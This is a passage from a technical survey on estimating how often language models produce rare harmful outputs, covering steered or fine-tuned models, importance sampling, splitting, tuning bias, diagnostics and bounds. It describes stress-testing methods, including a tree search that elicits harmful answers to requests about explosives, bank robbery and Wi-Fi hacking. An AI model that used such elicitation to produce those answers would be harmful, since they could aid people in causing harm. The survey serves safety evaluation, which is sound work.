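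How well steering worked also depended heavily on the behaviour. It always reached the 10% threshold for swearing, em dashes, repeated words and Chinese characters, but never for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT or phrases like "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups included rare and fairly common cases. Angell and colleagues' success with refusals and sycophancy may therefore not carry over to any given kind of harm.

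Xun and colleagues also tried the low-compute methods on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the KL divergences were still high. On the small model, they tested two behaviours that only a judge model can recognise, encouraging the user to commit suicide and falsely claiming to have a body, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. These behaviours were only moderately rare, with probabilities of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, but every method did worse on them, partly because the answers were long.

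### What the benchmark implies for the estimates

Xun and colleagues also used the altered models to estimate each event's probability from 960 draws. By the rule above, 1,394 of the 4,968 models that passed the threshold needed fewer than 960, and their estimates had a median error of 7%. Estimates from the other models were mostly too low, and the more draws a model needed, the larger the gap.

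On average, the best prompt-based methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90. With its largest budget of about four million inferences, fine-tuning was off by a factor of about four.

Plain counting would have done better at that budget. Three quarters of the budget went on ordinary responses from the tested model, which supplied the examples for fine-tuning. On the rarest task, those three million responses contain about 30 examples, so counting them estimates the probability with a relative error of about 18%. The comparison somewhat favors counting, because the researchers chose events common enough for counting to provide the true answers. Even so, collecting true examples to build an altered model makes little sense if the only goal is to estimate a single probability.

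An altered model is worth building when someone can do so without collecting many true examples, as Yang and colleagues do, or can use it for many prompts, as Angell and colleagues do. The benchmark didn't test iterative unalignment because it allowed only a yes-or-no label for each response and excluded methods that need a graded signal.

### Choosing where a bridge should start

An altered model that is too far away for a single step may still be a good starting point for a bridge. For the path described earlier, which starts from an altered model, the two KL divergences indicate how many steps the bridge needs.

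The path sampling integrand on that path is the average of log [p(y)/q(y)] over harmful outputs. At the altered model it equals log [p(H)/q(H)] minus the reverse KL, and at the tested model it equals log [p(H)/q(H)] plus the forward KL. Its slope at each point is the variance of log [p(y)/q(y)] there, so these variances add up, over the whole path, to

forward KL + reverse KL.

If annealed importance sampling uses K small, equal steps and perfect kernels, the variance of its log weight is about this sum divided by K. This matches the earlier Gaussian example, where each divergence is 12.5 and 25 steps gave a variance of 1.

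For the swearing task, a bridge from the fine-tuned model would need about seven steps to bring the variance down to 1, and a bridge from the prompted model would need about 50. Going from the prompted model in a single step would instead take about 3 × 10¹¹ draws. Building the prompted model took only 19,000 inferences, so the bridge appears to need far less computation than the single step.

The problem is again that this assumes perfect kernels. Small rewrites along the path may gradually make strange sentences more natural, but they may never reach a kind of harm that the altered model doesn't produce. A good starting point should therefore have a low forward KL, even if its reverse KL is somewhat higher.

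In the benchmark, generating each response with one of up to 16 system prompts, instead of always using the best one, lowered the forward KL and left the reverse KL about the same. Blending an altered model with the tested model, as Angell and colleagues do, lowered both divergences for every method Xun and colleagues tried it with.

Choosing among candidates is harder because the forward KL requires true examples. The best of the benchmark's four selection rules estimates the reverse KL from each candidate's own outputs. Angell and colleagues' rule targets the forward KL but did less well, perhaps because it can use only the harmful outputs that the candidates produced.

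## How does tuning change the estimate?

Users of these methods must choose how many intermediate distributions to use, how many kernel moves to make, which score or grouping to follow and which altered model to sample from. These choices can change the variance, which is how widely the estimates from different runs scatter around the true value. They can also introduce bias, an error that remains however many runs are averaged. Even when the average over all possible runs is correct, they can make almost every run's estimate too low, because that average depends on a few very large estimates that rarely occur.

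### A correct average that few runs come near

Suppose the harm event has two parts, with probabilities of 1 and 9 in a million, so that p(H) = 10⁻⁵. An altered model produces the smaller part in a quarter of its outputs and the larger part in one in a million. With 1,000 draws per run, about 999 runs in 1,000 contain roughly 250 outputs from the smaller part, each with a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶, and none from the larger. Each of these runs gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, even though the effective sample size (ESS) of its harmful outputs is about 250, which looks adequate.

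The remaining 1 run in 1,000 contains an output from the larger part. That output has a weight of 9, which raises the run's estimate by 9/1,000 to about 0.009, or 900 times the true value. The average over all runs is 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.009 = 10⁻⁵, which is correct.

Repeating the experiment is unlikely to expose the problem, because a hundred runs have a 90% chance of all giving the same wrong value. A researcher who did see 0.009 might dismiss it as a glitch, even though it would be the only evidence of the larger part.

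With better tuning, fewer runs miss the larger part. Those that do still return 10⁻⁶, and the average stays at 10⁻⁵.

| Chance that a run finds the larger part | Estimate when it does | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| 99 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

A change can reduce the variance without making the typical estimate more accurate. If half the draws came from the tested model instead, no weight could exceed 2, and the standard deviation of the estimate would fall by more than half. But the larger part would still appear in only one run in 200, so the typical estimate would still be ten times too low.

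Choosing settings by how well repeated runs agree is risky, because runs that all miss the same outputs agree very well. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two constructed estimators, one of which is usually too low and occasionally far too high. In about 100 repetitions, its high values may not appear, and it then has a smaller squared error than the other estimator. In a million repetitions, they do appear, and its squared error is larger.

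### Intermediate distributions and kernel moves

In annealed importance sampling, the number and spacing of the intermediate distributions affect only the variance, but with too few of them a typical run gives an estimate that is far too low. In path sampling, too few intermediate distributions also cause bias. With two intervals in the twenty-token example, every run overestimates Z by a factor of about 1.4, apart from random error.

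The effect of kernel moves differs between the methods in the same way. In the earlier Gaussian example with slow kernels, the states lag behind the moving distribution by up to 1.7 with 25 steps and one move at each. The weights in annealed importance sampling correct for this lag on average, but they become very uneven. Path sampling has no weights to correct it, so with the same states its estimate of log Z is too low by 5.8, which makes its estimate of Z too small by a factor of about 340. Averaging more runs does not remove this error.

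A budget of ten times as many moves would allow either ten moves at each of the 25 distributions or one move at each of 250.

| | Ten moves at each of 25 | One move at each of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed importance sampling: ESS as a share of runs | 13% | 16% |
| Path sampling: error in Z | 40% too low | 58% too low |

Neal's advice to prefer more distributions therefore holds for annealed importance sampling, but path sampling does better here with more moves at each.

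The kind of move also affects the estimate. Parulekar and Liu compared gradient-guided moves with purely random ones in their splitting method. The best random version typically had 2.1 times the loss of the best guided version, despite making twice as many moves. A more elaborate kernel, which also adapts its moves to the local shape of the distribution, did not improve the results enough to justify the extra computation.

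### The strength of a tilt

A tilt that is too strong can also give an estimate that is correct on average but far too low in a typical run. In the twenty-token example, the best tilt for this purpose is near λ = ln 9, where 10,000 draws give a relative error of about 2% if Z is known. Doubling λ makes practically every draw harmful, but it rarely produces outputs with exactly ten bad tokens, which account for most of the probability of harm.

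In 55% of runs, none of the 10,000 draws from the stronger tilt has ten or eleven bad tokens. These runs typically give an estimate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than 100 times too low. A setting can therefore have a hit rate of nearly 100% and still give a poor estimate. In this case, the low ESS of about 4 indicates the problem. Each additional bad token divides an output's weight by 81, so a few outputs with twelve bad tokens dominate the sum.

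### Groups, checkpoints and sample size

Liu and colleagues measured how much the settings of weighted ensemble sampling affect its performance. On the story about a cabinet, the gain over counting was 2.16 when they grouped prefixes by activations and then by score, 0.38 when they used the score alone, and 0.18 when they grouped prefixes at random. With random grouping, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero, compared with the 84% expected from counting. Resampling then copies prefixes regardless of how likely they are to lead to the target output, so it loses variety without any benefit. The nonzero estimates averaged about twenty times the reference value. Despite these worse results, random grouping had an effective sample size (ESS) of 4,085, compared with about 750 for the other versions, because its weights were more even.

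They also varied one setting at a time, using a story that begins "Once upon a time, there was a". The default used 12 groups, a checkpoint every four tokens and 14,336 samples per run. Counting toxic stories among about a million ordinary outputs gave a reference value of 2.19 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows results over 40 runs.

| Setting | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that return zero | ESS |
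|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 17.5% | 635 |
| 4 groups | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 644 |
| 16 groups | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 27.5% | 638 |
| 24 groups | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% | 640 |
| Checkpoint every 2 tokens | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 631 |
| 12,048 samples | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.5% | 345 |
| 18,192 samples | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5% | 1,256 |

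Four other ways of forming the groups gave averages between 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. In theory, all these settings give unbiased estimates, so the averages should approach the same value. With 24 groups, the usual calculation gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 0.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times below the reference. The reference is based on about 23 toxic stories, and its relative error of about 21% is too small to explain the gap.

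The shortfall probably arises because the 40 runs include none of the rare ones with very high estimates. If ordinary-looking stories hold nearly all the probability and fall into one of 24 groups, that group gets about 600 of the 14,336 places, and each of its stories has a weight of about 0.0017. A single toxic story in that group would then add more than 70 times the reference value to the estimate. If such stories account for the whole shortfall, they would appear in about one run in 80, and 40 runs would miss them 60% of the time.

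The results for sample size fit this explanation. Using 16% fewer samples than the default can't change the true average of an unbiased estimator, but the observed average fell by a factor of 20. The ESS was nearly the same for 12 groups as for 24. The setting with 24 groups also had the smallest standard deviation in the experiment, so anyone who chose the setting whose runs agreed most would have chosen one of the worst.

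### The altered model

The main trade-off in tuning an altered model is between making harmful outputs common and keeping their proportions right. Yang and colleagues examined this by fixing the strength of the penalty that keeps their altered model close to the model being tested. With a weak penalty, the altered model concentrated on the outputs the training signal favours most, and the estimates were far too low. With a strong penalty, harmful outputs remained so rare that many batches contained none. Their adaptive rule, which adjusts the strength during training, avoided both problems.

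The form of the penalty also mattered. The variance formula contains D, the relative variance of the weights among harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of penalising D directly, but even the best one left the weights spread over many more orders of magnitude than the reverse KL penalty did. D looks small when it is computed from a batch that misses a neglected kind of output, so the penalty weakens as the neglect gets worse.

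Training the model's weights worked better than adding a trained vector to its activations or logits, especially when the estimate had to be highly accurate. On events defined by the profanity classifier, Gemma-2 with a trained logit vector needed more samples than counting did at strict accuracy levels, while Gemma-2 with trained weights still needed fewer.

The search method also made a difference. Yang and colleagues used the same kinds of vector but chose them with a cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples candidates and moves towards the best ones. This gave no measurable gain over counting for single-token events in 50-token outputs. Angell and colleagues use cross-entropy search for an easier task, choosing only a few settings for a steering direction they already have.

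Angell and colleagues checked that choice by comparing the selected model with others steered at various fixed strengths. For each, they measured the mean squared difference between estimates from 500 draws and counts from 10,000. The selected model had the smallest error for every language model tested. But unless the differences are on a logarithmic scale, this measure barely reflects accuracy on rare harms. Estimating zero when the true probability is 10⁻⁴ adds only 10⁻⁸ to the squared error, whereas a 10% error on a probability of 0.1 adds 10⁻⁴.

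### Adapting during a run

Settings that depend on the samples they are applied to can cause bias. A simple case is a developer who samples until the first harmful output appears and reports one divided by the number of draws. The average of this estimate is

p(H) × ln(1/p(H)) / (1 − p(H)),

which is 13.8 times too high when the harm probability is one in a million. The last draw was certain to be harmful, because that is when sampling stopped, so it shouldn't count as an ordinary random draw. If sampling stops at the r-th harmful output, after n draws, the unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1). With 100 hits, the difference between this and r/n is only about 1%.

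Adaptive levels raise the same issue. Suppose a splitting run has 1,000 outputs with distinct scores and sets the next level at the 100th highest score. The 99 outputs above that level are a fair sample of everything above it, as they would be with a level fixed in advance. The 100th output doesn't belong to that sample because it defines the level, so the unbiased factor is 99/1,000. Using 100/1,000 overestimates the chance of passing the level by 1%.

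With perfect kernels, that bias grows to about 5% over five levels. With only 100 outputs per level (N = 100), ten of which pass, it grows to 69%. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/N, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√N. In Parulekar and Liu's runs, the bias could add at most about 3%, far less than the errors from their prior.

In *Unbiasedness of Some Generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2016) show that their algorithm gives an unbiased estimate for any score and any number of samples. The algorithm discards every sample at or below the new level, including ties, and computes the estimate using the number that remain. It replaces each discarded sample by copying a surviving path up to the point where it first passes the level, then continuing with fresh random steps. Text generated token by token is such a path, so the result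 can apply to language models if the tested model writes the new endings. Ties would be common with a judge that gives only a few different grades.

Sequential Monte Carlo often uses the current particles to adapt settings other than its levels, such as the next value of β or the size of the kernel's moves. The usual proof of unbiasedness then doesn't apply, because it requires these settings to be fixed in advance. Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2016) prove in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* that the estimates still converge to the correct value as the number of particles, N, grows. For a broad class of samplers, the limiting variance is the same as if the ideal settings had been known from the start. The bias typically shrinks as 1/N, so with many particles it is much smaller than the random error. These results hold for large N and don't establish how many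 particles are enough to reach an isolated kind of harm.

Not all adaptation causes bias. Weighted ensemble sampling, for instance, stays unbiased when it forms its groups from the current prefixes.

Combining batches can introduce bias even when each batch is unbiased. In the two-output example with poor coverage, about nine runs in ten return 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the tenth returns 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. A plain average gives the correct value, 10⁻⁶. Statisticians often weight results by the inverse of their estimated variance instead. The nine runs that miss output B have small estimated variances, so together they would receive more than 99.9% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 0.8 × 10⁻⁶.

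### Tune first, then freeze

The simplest safeguard against bias is to tune on a pilot run, freeze every setting, and estimate the harm probability from fresh outputs. Because the new outputs don't influence the settings, the estimate averages exactly p(H) for any settings the pilot selects, and therefore also across all possible pilots. This argument requires the estimate to be unbiased under every setting the pilot might select. Sampling from an altered model that can't produce some of the tested model's harmful outputs would fail this condition.

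Yang et al. and Angell et al. both follow this procedure. Parulekar and Liu apply a smaller version of it within each level. During the first 126 of 900 moves, they adjust the step size so that the kernel accepts about 57% of its proposals. They then keep the step size fixed, so the remaining moves form a valid Markov chain.

The pilot's results can still be used in the estimate. Each round's estimate is unbiased if its settings were fixed before the round began, and an average of these estimates is also unbiased if its weights were fixed in advance. Choosing which rounds to include after seeing their estimates would bias the average.

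Freezing removes the bias from adaptation but doesn't correct for outputs the pilot missed. If the pilot never finds the larger part in the missed-mode example, it may well select an altered model that almost never produces that part. The final estimate is then still unbiased, but in nearly every run it is ten times too low.

### Tuning with the answer in hand

Published experiments often use events with known probabilities, which makes it possible to tune in ways that real use does not allow. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, replacing an estimate x with

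a xᶜ + b.

They fitted a, b and c separately for each method, model and kind of prompt. To adjust the estimate for one token, they used the true probabilities of the other tokens in that set.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the adjustment avoids when b is positive. But the adjustment also hides consistent errors. If a method's estimates were always exactly 100 times too low, setting a = 100 would make them perfect. The adjusted scores therefore measure how much information the estimates contain, not how accurate they were before adjustment.

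Nobody can fit this adjustment for a harm probability that is too small to measure by counting. Wu and Hilton's reference values took billions of prompts, and a developer who could run that many would not need the estimate. A developer could fit the adjustment to more common harms, but would then have to assume that the errors follow the same pattern for rarer ones.

Parulekar and Liu avoid the adjustment by scoring the original estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The symmetric version of this loss is about 3 for an estimate that is ten times too low. For an estimate of zero, it is about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and more than 1,000 when that probability is 10⁻⁶. These values depend on a small constant that Parulekar and Liu add to keep the loss finite, but varying the constant over four orders of magnitude did not change the ranking of the methods.

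They also tuned their method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can measure, and used only four of the eight kinds of prompt during development. A developer could do the same, but the settings may not suit rarer events, and some of the resulting estimates for rare tokens were still far too low.

Choosing which results to feature can have a similar effect to fitting them to the reference value. For the cabinet story, Liu and colleagues tried 32 groupings based on the model's internal signals. The average estimates ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the reference value was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Four of the 32 averages were within 5% of the reference, and the paper's main comparison features three of them. The standard errors were at least a quarter of the estimate, so agreement within 5% is partly luck. The grouping that Liu and colleagues recommend averages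 the final layer's activations over all the tokens written so far. It also did fairly well on three other stories, with estimates 4%, 10% and 31% too low. A developer without reference values could not choose among the 32 groupings in a similar way.

### What to disclose

Parulekar and Liu give enough detail for someone else to repeat their estimates, including the population size, the share kept at each level, the number of moves, the step-size rule and the data behind the prior. For a harm probability, a full report would include:

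- the prompt, the sampling settings, the judge and its cut-off, which together define the quantity being estimated;
- the intermediate distributions or levels, or the rule that places them, and the score or grouping behind them;
- the kernel, the number of moves at each distribution, and the share of proposals it accepts;
- how the altered model was made, including its training data and any mixing with the tested model;
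- every configuration tried, including those abandoned, how the final one was chosen, and whether that choice used a known probability;
- which settings changed during the run, what decided when sampling stopped, and whether the final estimate used fresh outputs;
- the estimate from every run, including zeros and extreme values, and the rule for combining them;
- the total computation, including tuning and failed attempts.

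## How can an estimate be checked when the true probability is unknown?

Publishing all the settings lets someone else repeat an estimate, but the repeat can be wrong in the same way. Comparing the estimate with the true harm probability would expose the error, but nobody knows the true probability of a rare harm. Several partial checks catch overestimates and programming errors fairly well, but most of them can fail to detect that an estimate missed a kind of harm, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

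### Comparing with a plain sample

The most trustworthy check is to count harmful outputs in a large ordinary sample from the tested model. Suppose a method estimates p(H) at 10⁻⁸ when the true value is 10⁻⁶. A sample of a million outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful output. If the estimate were right, that chance would be 1%, so a single harmful output is strong evidence that the estimate is too low. The same sample can reveal an overestimate. If the method estimates 10⁻⁵ and is right, the sample should contain about ten harmful outputs, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

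This check relies on counting, so it can't distinguish between probabilities well below one divided by the sample size. An accurate reference value requires a sample much larger than one divided by the probability. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the 4.3 billion prompts behind their reference values give a relative error of about 5% for a probability of 10⁻⁷ and 15% for 10⁻⁸.

A developer can test a method on more frequent harms and hope its accuracy carries over to rarer ones. Grosse and colleagues discuss the same strategy for marginal likelihoods and warn that problems small enough to solve exactly may not resemble the hard ones. They also warn against relying on agreement between methods, because very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth. With language models, two methods that share an altered model, a score or a judge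 can easily miss the same harmful outputs.

### What the weights reveal

Diagnostics based on the importance weights need no extra sampling, and one of them catches programming errors. The weights of all outputs from the altered model, including harmless ones, should average 1, because the average of p(y)/q(y) over draws from q is the sum of p(y), which is 1. An average far above 1 almost certainly means that the code computes some probabilities wrongly. But an average near 1 doesn't show that the sample contains any harmful outputs, because they contribute only p(H) to it.

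The effective sample size (ESS) also depends on which outputs the sample contains. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the χ² divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The ESS of N draws estimates N/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence between the altered model and the ideal proposal. In the two-output example with poor coverage, N/(1 + χ²) is exactly 2.5 for 1,000 draws, but the ESS is 100 times as large in the nine runs out of ten that miss output B.

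Another diagnostic is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, much as adaptive path sampling's stopping rule does. A heavy tail is a warning sign. In the nine runs without B, every harmful output has the same weight, so there is no tail to fit.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a related test, which is to keep sampling until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, is unreliable in general. With high probability, sampling will stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient.

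One suggested alternative is to measure the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over many runs. In the two-output example, this share is 0.4% in a run without B and about 71% in a run with one B, and it averages 7%. That average would reveal the problem, but there is a 37% chance that ten runs would all miss B.

### How many draws are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_H, the tested model restricted to its harmful outputs, to the altered model q. It is the average of log [p_H(y)/q(y)] over outputs y drawn from p_H. Since D equals the forward KL plus log [1/q(H)], e^D equals exp(forward KL)/q(H), the rule that Xun and colleagues applied to their altered models.

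The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates for rare events, is more careful. With N = e^(D + t) draws, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(log [p_H(y)/q(y)] > D + t/2),

where y is a true harmful output. The second term is small only if most harmful outputs have log ratios near or below the average.

In the two-output example, D is 2.45, so the rough rule gives only 12 draws. But B holds a fifth of the harm probability and has a log ratio of 7.6, far above the average. The second term therefore stays at 0.89 until N reaches about 350,000, when the limit on the error drops to 8%. That limit is cautious, since the variance formula gives a relative error of 10% at about 40,000 draws. Even so, 12 draws are too few, because they would almost never include B. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*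 gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which settles the cases that the theorem leaves open.

All these formulas depend on the true harmful outputs, which the user doesn't have. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that it makes little sense to ask a practitioner to compute the sample size this way. The formulas are more useful for planning. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that a user can meet such a condition either by drawing more samples or by reducing the divergence with a tempering scheme, as annealed importance sampling does.

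### Lower bounds from any unbiased estimate

An unbiased estimate of p(H) that can't be negative gives a lower bound on p(H), even if its variance is unknown. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is at least c times p(H) is at most 1/c, since otherwise those high values alone would push its average above p(H). Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence.

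Repeated runs tighten the bound, because the chance that the estimates from m independent runs are all at least c times too high is at most 1/cᵐ. With ten runs, a user can divide the smallest estimate by 1.35 instead of 20. The bound holds only if the user fixes the number of runs in advance. Choosing the largest estimate from several configurations would also invalidate the bound, because each configuration adds another chance of a large overestimate.

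Grosse and colleagues call such an estimate a *stochastic lower bound*. Annealed importance sampling gives one whatever the quality of its kernels, and so does sequential Monte Carlo on a fixed path. Path sampling doesn't automatically give one, because its estimate of Z is too high on average even without integration error. Splitting on a fitted prior doesn't automatically give one either.

If the runs miss a kind of harm, the lower bound is still valid but loose. In the missed-mode example from the discussion of tuning, where p(H) is 10⁻⁵, ten runs will almost always give 10⁻⁶ each, and the lower bound is then 7.4 × 10⁻⁷. That is enough to show that the model fails a safety limit of 10⁻⁷, but not to show whether it meets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which it also fails. The example also shows that Markov's inequality can't be tightened much, because about one run in 1,000 is 900 times too high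 and the most the inequality permits is one in 900.

### Upper bounds need an exact harmful output

An upper bound would be more useful for showing that a model is safe. Grosse and colleagues obtain one for marginal likelihoods by running the backward chain from the proof of unbiasedness, which has to start from an exact draw from the target distribution. Each backward run gets the same weight w as a forward run through the same states. The same proof with the two chains exchanged shows that the average of 1/w over backward runs is at most 1/p(H). By Markov's inequality, 1/w then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20/p(H), so p(H) is below 20w with 95% confidence.

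The forward and backward runs bound the true value from opposite sides, and with good kernels the bounds get closer as the number of intermediate distributions grows. The gap between the forward and backward average log weights also limits how far the sampler's outputs can be from the target distribution, so a small gap is evidence of good coverage. The forward weights alone can't provide this evidence.

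Zhao and colleagues extended these two-sided bounds to sequential Monte Carlo on language models. The upper bound needs one exact sample from the target. The algorithm places this sample among the other particles and keeps at least one copy of its prefix through every resampling step. In a test on toxic stories, both bounds tightened as particles were added. The bounds were tight with orders of magnitude fewer particles when the sampler used a learned twist function to choose tokens than when it drew them from the tested model.

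They also used the bounds to compare samplers. For a softer toxicity target, a model trained with the reinforcement learning method PPO had a lower reverse KL than their twisted sampler (0.98 against 1.11) but a higher forward KL (1.32 against 1.07). Reverse KL is measured on each sampler's own outputs, so using it alone would have favoured PPO, although PPO covered the toxic stories less well.

An exact sample is hard to get when the harm is rare. Grosse and colleagues get one by drawing parameters from the prior and generating data from them, which makes those parameters an exact posterior draw for that data. They know of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. With a language model, one can similarly generate an output and run the judge on it, which gives an exact sample for whichever verdict the judge returns, but that verdict is almost always "harmless". Zhao and colleagues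 report that finding one sufficiently toxic story by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. For a harm probability of one in a billion, finding one harmful output would take about a billion attempts.

Exact harmful outputs can reveal a coverage failure. In the two-output example, ten of them have an 89% chance of including B. If B is included, the failure is obvious because its weight is 625 times A's. But collecting ten takes about ten million ordinary outputs, and counting the harmful ones among those already estimates the probability with a relative error of 32%. About 22,000 draws from the altered model would have the same chance of including B, but a user who doesn't know that B exists has no reason to draw that many.

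Harmful outputs take less computation to obtain from an altered model or a Markov chain, but they aren't exact samples. If the sampler misses B, the backward runs will all start from A and give an upper bound that is too low. One compromise is to compute two-sided bounds for a more frequent harm, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and use the same settings for the rare one. Like Grosse and colleagues' simulated data, this gives a rough indication of accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

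### Searching the tree of continuations

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of bound for a single prompt. The first is the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact confidence interval for a count. Its lower end is the hit probability that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many hits as were observed, and its upper end is the hit probability that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than that many. With no hits in N outputs, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is about 3.7/N.

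The second is a lower bound with no sampling error. The possible outputs form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the algorithm explores a small part of it.

1. Choose the most promising partial output. The score combines its probability with how closely the model's internal activations point in a "harmful" direction, computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers.
2. Extend it with each of the K most probable next tokens.
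3. Ask the judge about each extension. If the judge labels one harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the rest to extend promising outputs with their most probable tokens.

The total can't exceed p(H) because it sums the probabilities of separate parts of the harm event. A poor choice of direction makes the bound smaller, but the bound is still valid.

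The table shows results with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method, a temperature of 1.0, and sampling restricted to the 20 most probable tokens. The judge looked for words from a fixed list.

| Model and request | Rate in plain sample | Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4, the same for "peaceful purposes" | 0 | 0 to 28% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
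| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, software for hacking Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 23.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, the tree search finds harmful answers where plain sampling finds none. This proves that such answers are possible and gives developers examples for further training. The last two rows show how loose the bound can be. For the Wi-Fi request, the tree bound is more than a hundred trillion times smaller than the rate in the plain sample, so a tiny lower bound is not evidence that the probability of harm is tiny. The bound is loose because the probability of harm is spread over a vast number of different answers. If each token of a 50-token answer has a probability of one half, the answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a few hundred such answers add up to very little.

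The method also assumes that a harmful partial output stays harmful however it continues. This holds if the judge looks for forbidden words, but a judge that reads the whole answer might change its verdict if the model later retracts the advice or reveals that it was fiction. The algorithm would then count harmless continuations as harmful, and the total could exceed p(H).

The tree gives no useful upper bound on p(H). Subtracting the probabilities of completed harmless answers from 1 gives a bound, but proving that p(H) is below one in a million would require harmless answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. Only completed answers count, because a harmless beginning can always turn harmful. The only upper bound that Nazeri and colleagues report is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs about 3.7 million outputs with no harmful ones to reach one in a million.

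### Scoring methods on known probabilities

Because bounds for a single estimate are so loose, much of the evidence for a method comes from benchmarks where the true probability is known. The ranking of methods then depends on how the benchmark penalises errors. For a true probability P and an estimate X, the loss that Parulekar and Liu propose is

P^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from P to X.

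The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, as the table shows for ε close to 0.

| α | Loss if ten times too high | Loss if ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the loss Wu and Hilton used. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a false alarm is much less serious than a missed danger.

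Raising α from 1.5 to 2 reverses the ranking of activation splitting and quadratic logit decomposition. At α = 2, splitting's losses for one, two and four layers were about 670, 20,500 and 4,500, compared with 8, 2,000 and 860 for quadratic logit decomposition. A few severe underestimates cause most of the difference. At α = 2, an estimate 10,000 times too low has a loss of about 10,000, while one 10,000 times too high has a loss of about 8.

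Errors in the reference values also affect the comparison. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 reference hits, splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 shrank, especially on the two-layer model. Splitting still did better at all three model sizes for tokens with 50 to 200 hits, so noise in the references doesn't explain the whole advantage.

Yang and colleagues measure error in orders of magnitude and call its 95th percentile the *quantile log error*. An estimate of zero has infinite error. They prefer this measure to the mean squared relative error because the squared relative error is at most 1 for any underestimate but 9,801 for an estimate 100 times too high. In the missed-mode example, the true mean squared relative error is about 810, almost all of it from the one run in 1,000 that finds the larger part, so a hundred repetitions would usually give 0.81. The quantile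 log error is 1 whether it is calculated exactly or from those hundred repetitions, which correctly reflects that the method's estimates are nearly always ten times too low.

However, the measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, so a method that returns zero in 4% of runs can still score well, while one that returns zero in 6% has an infinite error. Computing the measure also requires the true value P. Without P, a user can measure only how closely the runs agree.

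### When the judge is wrong

The checks so far concern the probability that the judge flags an output as harmful. An accurate estimate of that probability can still be a poor measure of real harm, because a better sampler does not correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose the tested model produces a truly harmful output once in a million attempts, and the judge always recognises it but also wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. A million outputs then contain about one real case and 100 false alarms, so 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless. The probability that the judge flags an output is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate of real harm.

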